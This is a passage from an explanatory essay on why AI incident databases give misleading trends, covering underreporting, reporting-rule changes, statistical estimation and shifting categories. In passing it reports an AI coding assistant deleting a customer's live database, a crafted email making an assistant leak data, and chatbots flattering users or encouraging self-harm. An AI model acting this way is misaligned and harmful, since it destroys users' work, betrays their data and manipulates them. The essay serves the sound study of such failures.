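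Which failures get recorded depends on a small number of people. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions to the AI Incident Database, 84% of them from 123 named contributors. Most of the contributors whom the editors asked said they submit articles they happen to read. If a few contributors lose interest in a subject, the database may receive fewer entries on it.

Even for well-known cases, it can be hard to define when an incident started and ended. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. Nobody knows exactly when the faulty parts of the system came into use, and the harm to the families has no clear end, so it isn't obvious which year to assign the harm to.

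### How much gets lost

No study has measured all six filters for one kind of AI failure, but several have measured one or two.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services between 2020 and early 2024. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, against 13.7% in the other services. The AI monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0% against 3.8%. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many monitors from other kinds of service. Such monitors can detect a slow server, but it was often users who found bad output. The 38.3% is a lower limit on the share of incidents the monitors missed, because the data don't include incidents that neither a monitor nor a person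 noticed.

Medical devices provide the best evidence on disclosure. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combines surveys of health professionals about devices of all kinds. About 45% had encountered an adverse event, meaning harm or a dangerous malfunction, and about 17% had ever reported one, though results varied widely between surveys. The share of events that get reported is probably lower than these figures suggest, because someone who saw ten events and reported one counts as a reporter. In the United States, hospitals and other facilities file only about 0.5% of device reports and voluntary reporters about 0.7%, according to *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. The companies that make or import the devices file nearly all the rest.

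The reports that do arrive are often poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports on AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received between 2010 and 2023. The event date was missing from 32%, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and the location was missing from all 943. Two reports were classified as deaths, but according to the text of both, the device was not involved. When the event date is missing, an analyst has to use the date the report arrived, which can place an old failure in a recent year.

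The reports also come from very few products. Two product types, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 63% of them, and the four most-reported types account for 82%. These figures come from a table by Babic and colleagues, who mistakenly say in their text that fewer than five devices account for over 98%. They warn against concluding that these products are worse than others, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

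Most AI medical devices have no adverse event reports. Among devices cleared up to July 2023, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reported adverse events for 5.2% and recalls for 5.8%. Reports of near misses are especially scarce. In a set of 266 reports cited in *From model failure to system harm*, 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Near misses are probably more common than harm in practice, so most are probably missing from the data. It is also difficult to identify which reports involve AI, because the standard naming system for medical devices has no codes for it. According to *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, researchers therefore had to screen reports by hand after language-processing software proved too inaccurate.

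Investors learn even less than regulators. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) tried to match 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database to companies listed in the United States. They excluded 243 incidents at private companies, 400 whose organisations they couldn't identify with confidence, 398 that named no particular firm, and 41 at foreign or delisted companies. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies. They then searched the reports each company filed with the US securities regulator over the following 12 months.

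Only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%, 95% interval 0.4% to 3.3%) were identifiable in the filings. For another three, the company mentioned a lawsuit or investigation without describing the incident. In 278 cases it wrote only in general terms about the same kind of technology or harm, and in 22 it wrote nothing related.

Companies that left incidents out of their filings did not necessarily break the law, because they only have to disclose what matters to investors. The incidents they disclosed mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings, such as a loss of about $304 million at the property company Zillow. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft account for 238 of the 307 incidents, and few AI failures are expensive enough to matter to investors in companies of that size. Filings are therefore a poor source for tracking failures that cause many small harms.

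### When the chance of a report changes

A database that misses most cases can still show the right trend if it records the same share of them each year. If a failure falls from 100 cases a year to 50 and the database records 20% of them, its count falls from 20 to 10, which correctly shows that cases halved. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about stable biases, which cancel out when an analyst compares two periods.

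Now suppose the failure happens 100 times in both years, but the chance of a report drops from 20% to 10% as the novelty fades. The database again records 20 reports in the first year and 10 in the second. An analyst who has only these counts can't tell whether the failure became half as frequent or didn't change.

Publicity after a scandal can make reported failures rise even as actual failures fall. Suppose a repair reduces the number of failures from 100 to 60, while a widely reported lawsuit raises the chance that each failure is reported from 10% to 30%. Reports then rise from 10 to 18, and the repair appears to have made the problem worse.

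If the rate and the inclusion probability both decline exponentially, their decay constants add up, so the half-lives combine as

1/T_recorded = 1/T_rate + 1/T_inclusion

In the earlier chatbot example, dangerous medical advice has a half-life of five years. If the chance that an incident is reported halves every two years, the recorded half-life is 1.4 years, so the slowest category appears to improve almost as fast as one with a half-life of a year.

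Stable bias doesn't distort the trend within a single category, but it can distort the trend in the total. In the earlier example, the taxi company's cars scraped 90 parked cars in the first year and 40 in the second, and they passed 10 stopped school buses in the first year and 16 in the second. If a database records 10% of the scrapes and 50% of the school bus incidents, it shows 14 incidents in the first year and 12 in the second. The recorded total falls by 14%, although the true total fell by 44%. An analyst who compares each category with the recorded total can therefore misjudge which failures are slow to fix.

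Changing attention is a serious problem for the AI Incident Database, whose annual total rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025. A 55% increase in the average probability that an incident is included could have produced this rise even if incidents had not become more common. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes Atherton as saying that growing media scrutiny explains part of the rise. Booth also reports that entries on AI discrimination and misinformation declined in 2025, while entries on harmful relationships with chatbots increased. Companies may have made progress on discrimination, or journalists may have shifted their attention to chatbots. MIT, which sorts the same database by type of risk, warns that voluntary reporting makes sampling bias inevitable and advises users to check apparent trends against other evidence.

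Reporting delays also distort the most recent figures. If a database receives 60% of a year's incidents by the end of that year and the rest later, the latest year's count will be too low, which can look like an improvement. Analysts can avoid this by comparing years at the same age, for example by counting only the entries that existed twelve months after each year ended.

### The US crash reports before and after June 2025

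Changes in reporting rules are easier to deal with, because analysts know when they happened. Until 16 June 2025, NHTSA required companies to report any crash of a car driving itself that caused property damage, however slight. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) then narrowed the rule. Companies must still report every crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a tow, or involves a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They have to report other crashes with property damage only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the self-driving car hit something.

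NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) explains that the agency made this change to filter out many minor cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary self-driving car. But crashes in which other drivers hit driverless cars from behind are the best candidate for a slow-to-fix failure in this field. Suppose a fleet has 100 minor crashes a year, and in 70 of them another vehicle hits the driverless car. If 42 of those 70 cause less than $1,000 of damage and go unreported, the recorded total drops from 100 to 58. The share in which the driverless car gets hit drops from 70% to 48%, even though the cars drive exactly as before.

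Waymo (2025) has therefore stopped comparing its rate of all crashes, including those with only property damage, with that of human drivers. It doesn't expect the new rule to affect its figures for injuries and airbags. This is clearly right for airbags, but the wording of the order leaves a small gap for injuries. If a car bumps into a stopped taxi, causes $800 of damage and leaves the passenger with a sore neck but no trip to hospital, the crash meets none of the criteria for reporting. A small part of any recent improvement in Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes could therefore come from the new rule.

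The number of records also falls because the order largely ended duplicate reporting. When Teoh and colleagues cleaned the data for 2021 to 2024, they reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents, partly because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had both reported every Cruise crash. Anyone who compares record counts from before and after June 2025 will see a decline even if the number of crashes stays the same.

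The usual remedy is to apply one fixed test of severity to the whole period, such as Teoh and colleagues' reasonable-person test. Under Jang's detailed rules for reading the companies' descriptions, a phrase such as "both vehicles sustained damage" doesn't make a crash serious, and neither does damage limited to exposed sensors. A fixed test works as long as it is strict enough to select only crashes that companies had to report under both the old and the new rules. It can't recover data on the minor crashes that companies no longer report, and it leaves fewer cases to analyse. Teoh and colleagues also consider reading the descriptions by hand unsustainable as fleets grow.

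A fixed test doesn't help if companies learn of different fractions of their crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns of this for driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. If the carmaker that relies on complaints installs the same technology, its crash count may rise even if its cars become safer.

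### Estimating the missing cases from two lists

Epidemiologists often estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two incomplete lists, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose one database has 200 incidents of a certain kind, another has 150, and 30 appear in both. The first database contains 30 of the second one's 150 cases, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all cases, the total is

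N = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The two lists together have only 320 different cases, so about 680 of the estimated 1,000 are missing from both. The 95% interval for the total is roughly 700 to 1,260, and it accounts only for chance variation.

The calculation assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. That assumption fails for the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, because both rely largely on news reports and, as Mengesha and colleagues note, their sources probably overlap a great deal. Suppose there are 1,000 cases, but journalists write about only 400. One database includes 200 of those, and the other independently includes 150. They will then share about 75 cases, and the estimate will be 200 × 150 / 75 = 400, which is the correct number of cases in the news but leaves out the other 600.

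The estimate can also be too high. If one list covers mainly English-language events and the other mainly events elsewhere, the overlap will be small for that reason alone. Missed matches also shrink the overlap. An analyst who overlooks 10 of the 30 shared cases gets an estimate of 1,500 instead of 1,000.

Matching cases across these databases is difficult. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found 77 results for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database had six. The estimated total would be six if all three OECD cases were among those six, and 18 if only one was. Neither estimate is a reliable measure of how often this happens.

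Capture-recapture is more useful when the second list draws on a different source, such as insurance claims or hospital records. Such a list can also reveal a change in reporting. For the failure that occurs 100 times a year while the news database's count drops from 20 to 10, insurers might independently record 50 cases each year. About 10 of those would also appear in the database in the first year, and about 5 in the second. The estimated total is 100 in both years, so the drop in the database's count reflects a change in reporting. With so few shared cases, though, the estimate for a single year could easily be wrong by half.

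### Comparing shares of reports

Drug regulators have a similar problem, because they receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took each drug. They often use the *proportional reporting ratio*, which compares a side effect's share of the reports on one drug with its share of the reports on all other drugs. A ratio of 2 or more, based on at least three cases, is a common reason to investigate.

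The same calculation works for chatbots. Suppose a regulator has 200 reports about one chatbot, 10 of them on dangerous medical advice, and 2,000 reports about other chatbots, 40 of them on such advice. The ratio is

(10/200) / (40/2,000) = 5% / 2% = 2.5

Then a newspaper reveals that the first chatbot flatters its users, and 600 people report the flattery. Dangerous advice now makes up 10 of 800 reports, or 1.25%, and the ratio drops to 0.6, although the number of reports on dangerous advice hasn't changed. The many reports on flattery have masked the few on dangerous advice. If the analyst leaves out the reports on flattery, the ratio returns to 2.5.

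A heavily reported product can also mask problems with other products. In Babic and colleagues' data, 7 of the 101 reports on software that analyses heart scans involved an injury, or 6.9%. For all other AI devices the figure was 77 of 842, or 9.1%, which gives a ratio of 0.8. But 42 of those 77 injuries came from the blood glucose monitors. Without the monitors' reports, the ratio is 1.1, so the heart software goes from slightly better than the other devices to slightly worse, although seven injuries are too few to show a real difference in either direction.

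Even without masking, the method is of little use for tracking persistent failures. It compares products with each other, so if every chatbot gives dangerous advice equally often, every ratio is 1. A high ratio is a good reason to examine a product more closely, but it doesn't measure a rate because it compares shares.

### Audits and surveys

A company can avoid most of the filters by having experts check every case in a random sample of its own logs. This can find failures that users didn't complain about, which is important because Potts and Sudhof estimate that users clearly signal only about one chatbot failure in eight.

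For less common failures, checking flagged and unflagged conversations separately is more efficient. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a month, and an automated monitor flags 10,000 of them. Reviewers check 500 of the flagged conversations and find 200 failures, which implies 4,000 failures among the 10,000. They also check 2,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and find four failures, which implies about 1,980 more. The monitor therefore catches about two thirds of all failures. The company can repeat the audit every few months to tell whether a drop in alerts means fewer failures or a less sensitive monitor.

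The estimate for the unflagged conversations is the least reliable because the sample contained only four failures. The true number of failures in those conversations could be anywhere between about 540 and 5,100. Even if the reviewers had found none in the sample, there could still be nearly 1,500.

It is easy to read too much into Chincholikar and Chawla's audit of their own search. They randomly chose 40 of the incidents for which they had found no disclosure, read all the relevant filings in full, and found nothing they had missed. From this they calculate, with 95% confidence, that their search missed disclosures for at most 7.2% of such incidents. But 20 of the 40 came from the 22 incidents with no related language in the filings. Only 20 came from the 278 with general language, and for that group the upper limit is about 14%, or just under 40 incidents. Even if the search missed that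 many, about 85% of the incidents would still be missing from the filings, so their main finding would hold.

An audit of logs measures what the system did, which may differ from the harm it caused. Reviewers can see that a chatbot gave dangerous advice, but they usually can't see whether anyone followed it. Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a failure, or become stricter over time. A company can check whether their standards have changed by mixing some old conversations into each new sample and comparing the new verdicts with the original ones.

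Surveys can find harms that don't appear in logs. Mengesha and colleagues recommend them for harms that are too private or diffuse for individual reports, and for those that have become very common, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent. Surveys can also measure exposure. In a December 2025 survey that Mengesha and colleagues cite, 32% of American adults had used chatbots for health information, twice as many as in 2024. If researchers also ask the same people whether they were harmed, they can calculate the rate of harm among users from one sample.

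When a harm is rare, mistaken survey answers can make a failure that is declining quickly look slow to fix. Suppose 0.5% of people have suffered a certain harm and another 1% wrongly say that they have, so the survey shows 1.5%. If the true figure halves, the survey shows about 1.25%, a fall of only 17%.

Surveys also rely on people knowing what happened to them. Someone whose loan application was rejected because of their postcode may never learn that a model made the decision, and would then answer "no" when asked about harm from AI. Finding such a failure requires examining the lender's decisions, for example by comparing rejection rates for similar applicants in different postcodes.

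## What happens to a trend when the categories change?

Even if every failure reached a database, someone would still have to sort the records into categories to track one type of failure over time. A category's count can then change when the failures haven't, because editors revise a definition, a new technology doesn't fit the old categories, two people label the same case differently, or a research team replaces the language model that does the labelling. Any of these can make a persistent failure seem less common.

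### Revised definitions and competing schemes

The definition of an incident determines which events get categorized, and it has already changed. Sidhu and colleagues report that McGregor's original definition for the AI Incident Database required AI systems to have caused, or very nearly caused, real-world harm. The current definition covers "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is "implicated". An editor who applied both definitions literally would admit more cases under the current one, although Sidhu and colleagues describe the change as a refinement that specifies who or what can be harmed.

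The database also hosts several taxonomies for sorting its incidents. One, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, classifies the harm, for example as injury or financial loss. Another, called Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), classifies what the system was for, which technology it used and what went wrong technically. MIT contributes one scheme for causes and one for areas of risk. Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of these to the full database. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 214 of more than 750 incidents had CSET labels in 2024, and 188 had GMF labels. A trend calculated from either set depends on which incidents the coders labeled.

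GMF also has no natural place for a deepfake that works as its maker intended, because nothing failed technically. If such misuse becomes more common, a growing share of the incidents in the database will have no technical cause to record.

Schemes based on cause and on harm can produce opposite trends from the same incidents. Suppose people use a chatbot equally often in two years, and its incidents are as follows:

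| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts that cause financial loss | 40 | 10 | −75% |
| Invented facts that cause injury | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Deliberate misuse that causes financial loss | 20 | 50 | +150% |
| **By cause:** all invented facts | 50 | 20 | −60% |
| **By harm:** all financial loss | 60 | 60 | 0% |

An analyst who sorts incidents by harm sees no change, while one who sorts them by cause sees that the developer has made good progress on invented facts but misuse has grown. Neither would notice that invented facts injure as many people as before, because seeing that requires labeling each incident by both harm and cause.

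The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts a much larger collection of news reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and describes each theme's share of the coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. These shares are not failure rates. Journalists select which stories to report, and a theme's share can also decline because coverage of other themes has grown, even if the failure it concerns is as common as ever. The trend also depends on which total is used. On its monitor's website, the OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

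### New technology in old categories

Categories based on technology age quickly. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a technology-based scheme from before the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, would now put most incidents under "other". Every named category would shrink as a share of the total, even if its failures were still happening at the same rate. If the editors then added a category for chatbots without reclassifying old cases, chatbot failures would appear to have started that year.

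AI agents are now causing the same difficulty. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events because general databases don't consistently note what the agent did, which tools it could use, how the problem entered the system and whether a safeguard held. It also separates real harm from demonstrations, which would otherwise both count as agent incidents. For example, a customer lost data when Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database, but nobody documented any harm to a customer when researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data.

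Only 184 of the registry's 487 records involve real harm. Vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations account for 285 of the records, and only 5 of those involve real harm. If security researchers publish more demonstrations next year, the number of recorded agent incidents will rise even if agents harm nobody. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against reading the registry's yearly figures as a trend in risk.

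Categories of behaviour or harm probably last longer than categories of technology. For example, "passes a stopped school bus" means the same thing whatever software a self-driving taxi uses.

### Two experts, eight models and ten incidents

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label the AI Incident Database's reports under five schemes: severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, seven broad domains of risk, and 24 subdomains. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well language models label such reports.

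The researchers picked ten incidents, one from each of the seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two experts separately read the original reports and labelled them, following the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating.

For severity and legal risk, which have ordered levels, MIT measured agreement with a statistic called quadratic weighted kappa:

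κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is the number of cases that one rater puts at level i and the other at level j, and Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance. The weight wᵢⱼ makes a disagreement of three levels count nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two experts scored 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on legal risk, which are "fair" and "moderate" on the usual scale.

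With agreement this low, a trend in severe incidents could change because a different person took over the coding. When CSET refined its definitions and examples, its coders disagreed less but still disagreed, partly because they had different cultural and personal experience.

MIT then compared the experts' consensus with the output of eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which the tracker was using at the time. Under the original instructions, every model comfortably exceeded the experts' level of agreement on causes, and none fell far short of it on domains and subdomains. But on legal risk, four of the eight models had negative scores, which means they agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict.

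The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where the models had disagreed with the consensus, and to propose five clarifications to the instructions. They tested each clarification alone and then all five together. With the combined version, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on all five schemes. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same label 94% of the time on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least consistent, at 69%.

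MIT plans a larger validation and intends to reclassify the full set of reports with a newly chosen model and the revised instructions. Reclassifying will probably improve the labels, but it will also change the tracker's trends all at once, for reasons unrelated to how AI systems behave.

Ten incidents are too few to establish how accurate the new labels are. A model that labelled all ten correctly could still have a true accuracy of only 69% (the lower end of the 95% interval). MIT itself treats differences of one or two incidents as noise. Severity has 100 ratings, one per incident for each of ten types of harm, but the ten ratings of a single incident aren't independent. The sample is also too small to show which categories a model tends to confuse, because it had only one or two incidents per domain, and seven domains allow 42 kinds of mistake, such as filing a privacy case under misinformation.

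MIT also developed and tested the revised instructions on the same ten incidents, so the instructions may fit those incidents better than others. MIT recognises this and will hold back a set of human-reviewed incidents for later checks.

The experts' agreement with each other is also an easy standard for a model to meet. Suppose two experts agree on eight cases out of ten and settle each of the other two by adopting one of their labels. Each expert then matches the consensus in nine cases on average. A model that matches it in eight has equalled the experts' rate of agreement but done worse than a typical expert.

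### How a few miscoded cases hide a persistent failure

Even rare classification mistakes can badly distort a trend if one category is much larger than another. This can happen even when overestimates and underestimates are fairly balanced, as they seem to be for MIT's models, which overestimated the legal risk level in 43% of the cases they got wrong and underestimated it in 57%.

Suppose a chatbot's use stays constant for five years. Repairs reduce category A, wrong opening hours, from 900 incidents a year to 28. Category C, dangerous medical advice, stays at 10. The coder recognises every C incident but mistakes 2% of the A incidents for C. The recorded number of C incidents is then

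at the start: 10 + 0.02 × 900 = 28

after five years: 10 + 0.02 × 28 ≈ 10.6

A failure that has not improved appears to have dropped by 62%. Its apparent half-life is about three and a half years, although it isn't declining at all. The size of the illusion depends on how often the coder makes this mistake:

| A incidents miscoded as C | Recorded C at the start | Recorded C after five years | Apparent change |
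|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 1% | 19 | 10.3 | −46% |
| 2% | 28 | 10.6 | −62% |
| 5% | 55 | 11.4 | −79% |

Recorded C still falls more slowly than the total, which drops by 96%, so an analyst would classify C as slow to fix. But the analyst would think the current repairs were gradually fixing it, and the company might see no reason to try anything else.

A new model can produce the same illusion in a single day. If A stays at 900 and the new model makes the mistake half as often, recorded C falls from 28 to 19.

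In principle an analyst can correct for miscoding. If the coder labels a fraction e of all other incidents as C and misses a fraction f of the real C incidents, and there are N incidents in total, then

true C = (recorded C − eN) / (1 − e − f)

With the figures from the start of the example, this gives (28 − 0.02 × 910) / 0.98 = 10. But e has to be very accurate. An analyst who believed it was 1% would estimate 19 C incidents at the start, and one who believed it was 3% would estimate fewer than one. Both would estimate about 10 after five years, so the first would conclude that dangerous advice had halved, and the second that it had increased more than tenfold.

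Ten test cases are too few to reliably catch this kind of error. If the coder miscodes 2% of A incidents, a sample of ten A incidents would include a miscoded one less than one time in five.

It is easier to reread every incident recorded under the small category. There are only 28 at the start, and a careful reader would find that 18 of them concern opening hours. This doesn't catch dangerous advice filed under A, so someone also has to read a sample of the A incidents.

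### Coding the same deaths twice

Health statisticians sort deaths by cause using the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which gets a new revision every 10 to 20 years. For deaths from 1999 onwards, the United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth, which has about 8,000 categories instead of 5,000. Some of the changes resemble the choice between classifying AI incidents by cause and classifying them by harm. For example, the ninth revision grouped transport accidents by type of vehicle, while the tenth groups them by the person injured, such as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

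To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, took about 1.85 million death certificates from 1996, 80% of that year's total, and classified them under both revisions. This is called double coding. For each cause of death it yields a *comparability ratio*:

comparability ratio = deaths under the new revision / deaths under the old revision

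The ninth revision attributed 17,791 of these deaths to septicemia (blood poisoning) and the tenth attributed 21,258, a ratio of 1.19. *Comparability ratio*, a page from the US public health agency CDC, gives a final ratio of 0.6974 for influenza and pneumonia. The new rules treat pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions, so coders more often choose one of those conditions as the underlying cause. Without a correction, deaths from influenza and pneumonia would have appeared to drop by 30% between 1998 and 1999, even if the actual number had stayed the same.

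Statisticians multiply the 1998 figure by the comparability ratio to compare it with the 1999 figure. The Wisconsin Department of Health Services' *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratio Table* gives an adjusted 379 septicemia deaths in the state for 1998, compared with an actual 376 in 1999. Dividing 379 by the ratio gives an original 1998 count of about 317, so the raw figures would have shown a rise of nearly a fifth when there was no real change.

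A team that changes its AI incident categories can use the same method. Suppose it recodes a set of old cases, and 100 of them count as misinformation under the old scheme but only 70 under the new one, a ratio of 0.7. If the team counted 120 misinformation incidents last year under the old scheme and 90 this year under the new one, the comparable figure for last year is 120 × 0.7 = 84. Misinformation incidents therefore rose by about 7%, although the raw counts fell by 25%.

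The ratio measures only the net effect of the change. Anderson and colleagues note that it can be 1.00 even when deaths have moved in and out of a category, if the numbers are equal. A table of how many cases moved from each old category to each new one is more informative. CDC cautions against applying the national ratios to particular ages, races or sexes, since the mix of causes differs between groups. For the same reason, a ratio from this year's AI incidents may be wrong for incidents from 2022, when the systems and their uses were different, so a team would do better to double-code cases from several years.

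Difficult cases can also drop out of the double-coded sample. The coding software rejected about a fifth of the 1996 certificates, and staff had manually coded only a small share of these when Anderson and colleagues published. Maternal deaths and deaths from the side effects of drugs were among the causes with too little data for a ratio. If an AI team double-codes only the incidents its model classifies easily, it will have no ratio for the unusual ones.

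### The break in American crime figures

The FBI's 2021 change of system shows what can go wrong even when statisticians have measured the effect of new categories. Since 1930 the FBI had collected totals in which police counted only the most serious offence in each incident, so a robbery that ended in murder counted only as a murder. The replacement, the National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS), records each incident separately, with up to ten offences. Hanson (2021), in *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)*, describes concerns that counting more than one offence per incident would make crime seem to rise.

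The FBI's *Effects of NIBRS on Crime Statistics, 2019* (2023) counts the same crimes under the old and new rules. The new rule raises the larceny count by 3.5% and the vehicle theft count by 4.5%, because the old rule left out thefts that accompanied a more serious crime. The murder count doesn't change. The burglary count falls by 2.2%, because a break-in at a storage facility now counts once instead of once for each unit.

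These differences are small and easy to correct, but missing data did serious damage. In January 2021 the FBI stopped accepting the old format, and many police agencies were not ready. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *NIBRS Estimation Project* reports that the agencies using the new system that year covered 65.7% of the population. In earlier years, about 95% to 98% of agencies had reported, according to an official in the Bureau's *Generating National Estimates of Crime Using NIBRS Data, Understanding the Transition*.

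The FBI initially said it would not compare 2021 with earlier years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIBRS Participation Rates and Federal Crime Data Quality*. It later published a comparison, but The Marshall Project's *The Problem With the FBI's Missing Crime Data* (2022) reports that neither the estimated 4% rise in murders nor the estimated 1% fall in violent crime was statistically significant. For 2022 the FBI accepted the old format again, which brought coverage back to 93.5%, according to The Highland County Press' *FBI Releases 2022 Crime in the Nation Statistics*.

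A regulator that introduces a better form for AI incidents should therefore keep accepting the old one until most companies have switched. Some companies may be reluctant to switch if the new form might make their incidents appear to increase. The FBI acknowledges that some police administrators were reluctant to adopt a crime reporting system for the same reason.

The old rule about the most serious offence also has a counterpart in AI records. MIT makes its models choose one category per scheme, so if an agent leaks private data and deletes files in the same incident, one of the two failures is left out of the domain counts. MIT suggests that models could instead score how relevant every category is. That would be an improvement, but if MIT then counted each incident under every relevant category, the totals for failures that tend to accompany others would rise, much as those for vehicle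 theft did.

### Rules for AI incident records

The most important precaution is to keep the original account of each incident. The FBI could convert its new records to the old format by deleting the lesser offences, but it couldn't convert old records to the new format, because an old return might record only that there were ten murders in a month. MIT can reclassify years of incidents because the AI Incident Database has kept the reports. GMF's coders also keep the passages they relied on and their reasons, and they mark each label as known or potential, so a later coder can check a label without starting again.

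Every label should carry the version of the taxonomy, the name of the coder or model, the version of the instructions and the date. Kumar and colleagues follow much of this practice. Each record in their registry has a permanent identifier and a supporting quotation. They keep a versioned table that links their records to an outside list of agent risks, and they mark labels that rules added later so that nobody mistakes them for a human coder's work. But their second reviewer saw the existing labels, so they have no measure of how often two people would independently agree.

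A few broad categories should stay fixed while the detailed ones change. The death statistics support this. The tenth revision changed how coders choose between several cancers on one certificate. This moved deaths between types of cancer, yet the ratio for all cancers together is 1.009. The detailed categories are still needed, because a slowly declining failure can easily go unnoticed within a broad one. If a detailed category suddenly shrinks while the broad one around it doesn't, the cases have probably moved to a neighbouring category.

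Whenever the scheme, the model or the instructions change, the team should recode the old cases and publish both sets of labels. This takes little work for AI incidents. Anderson and colleagues had to process nearly two million certificates, but the AI Incident Database had only about 1,700 incidents in September 2026, so a model could label all of them under both the old and new instructions. Running each version several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance. A model may do worse on older incidents if their reports contain less detail, so human reviewers should check a sample from every period.

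Records in the "other" category need regular reading. If the category grows from 5% to 30% of a constant total, the named categories fall from 95% to 70%, and someone who looked only at those would see a decline of about a quarter. Kumar and colleagues marked 36 records as outside the scope of the list of agent risks instead of forcing them into the nearest category. If such cases start to resemble each other, they deserve their own category, with a history that the team reconstructs from the old reports.

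Some labels will remain disputed, but an analyst can test whether they matter. Kumar and colleagues flagged records in which it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. They found real harm in 33% of the records where they decided it had. Reassigning the disputed records to make that figure as low or as high as possible gave a range of 27% to 42%. If a trend holds however the disputed records in each year are assigned, disagreement over those labels can't explain it.

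### One standard or several?

People who work with incident data disagree about whether everyone should use the same categories. Simon Mylius, who works on MIT's tracker, told TIME that without a comprehensive structure it is "very, very difficult to see patterns over whole datasets". The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* offers a global benchmark for reports but lets countries decide how they respond. With a common scheme, a regulator in one country could check whether a failure that persists there has declined elsewhere.

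The AI Incident Database, by contrast, hosts several classification schemes and endorses none, because its founders assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Users also need different information, since an engineer wants to know what went wrong and a lawyer wants to know who was harmed and how. CSET has sorted the database's incidents by six mechanisms through which harm arises, and argues that one approach to prevention won't suit all six. A single international standard might also take years to negotiate and be out of date by the time it was agreed.

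Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions from taxonomies. Countries eventually have to reconcile their definitions of an incident, because those determine what a company must report. Taxonomies can coexist, since people use them to answer different questions about the same event. But Sidhu and colleagues also say that analysis across many incidents requires a common taxonomy.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. To follow a failure over time, an analyst needs one scheme applied consistently to every incident, but it doesn't have to be the only scheme. The trouble with the AI Incident Database in 2024 was that each of its two main taxonomies covered under a third of the incidents, not that there were two. When people did all the labeling, every extra scheme took time away from the others, which was a good reason to choose one. That reason is much weaker now that language models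 can label incidents, provided that someone checks their labels.

Parallel schemes offer some protection when one of them changes. If privacy failures appear to drop by half after one scheme is revised, but an unrevised scheme shows no change in the same incidents, the drop is probably an artefact of the revision. With a single standard, a revision would break every series at once, as happened to every cause-of-death series in 1999.

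The best remaining argument for a standard is that with several schemes, people can choose which trend to cite. In the invented example, the developer could advertise the 60% fall by cause, and a critic could reply, just as correctly, that financial losses hadn't fallen at all. This would be limited if every database labelled its incidents by the same few types of harm and behaviour, then added its own schemes.

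## How much data does it take to see a rare failure decline?

Even with complete records and fixed categories, counts go up and down by chance. In the first example, driverless taxis passed 10 stopped school buses in their first 10 million miles and 16 in the next 20 million, so the rate fell by 20%. If the true rate hadn't changed, a fall at least this large would still happen by chance more than one time in three.

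### The interval around a small count

The usual model for rare events is the Poisson distribution. If failures occur independently and a period should bring m of them on average, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) mᵏ / k!

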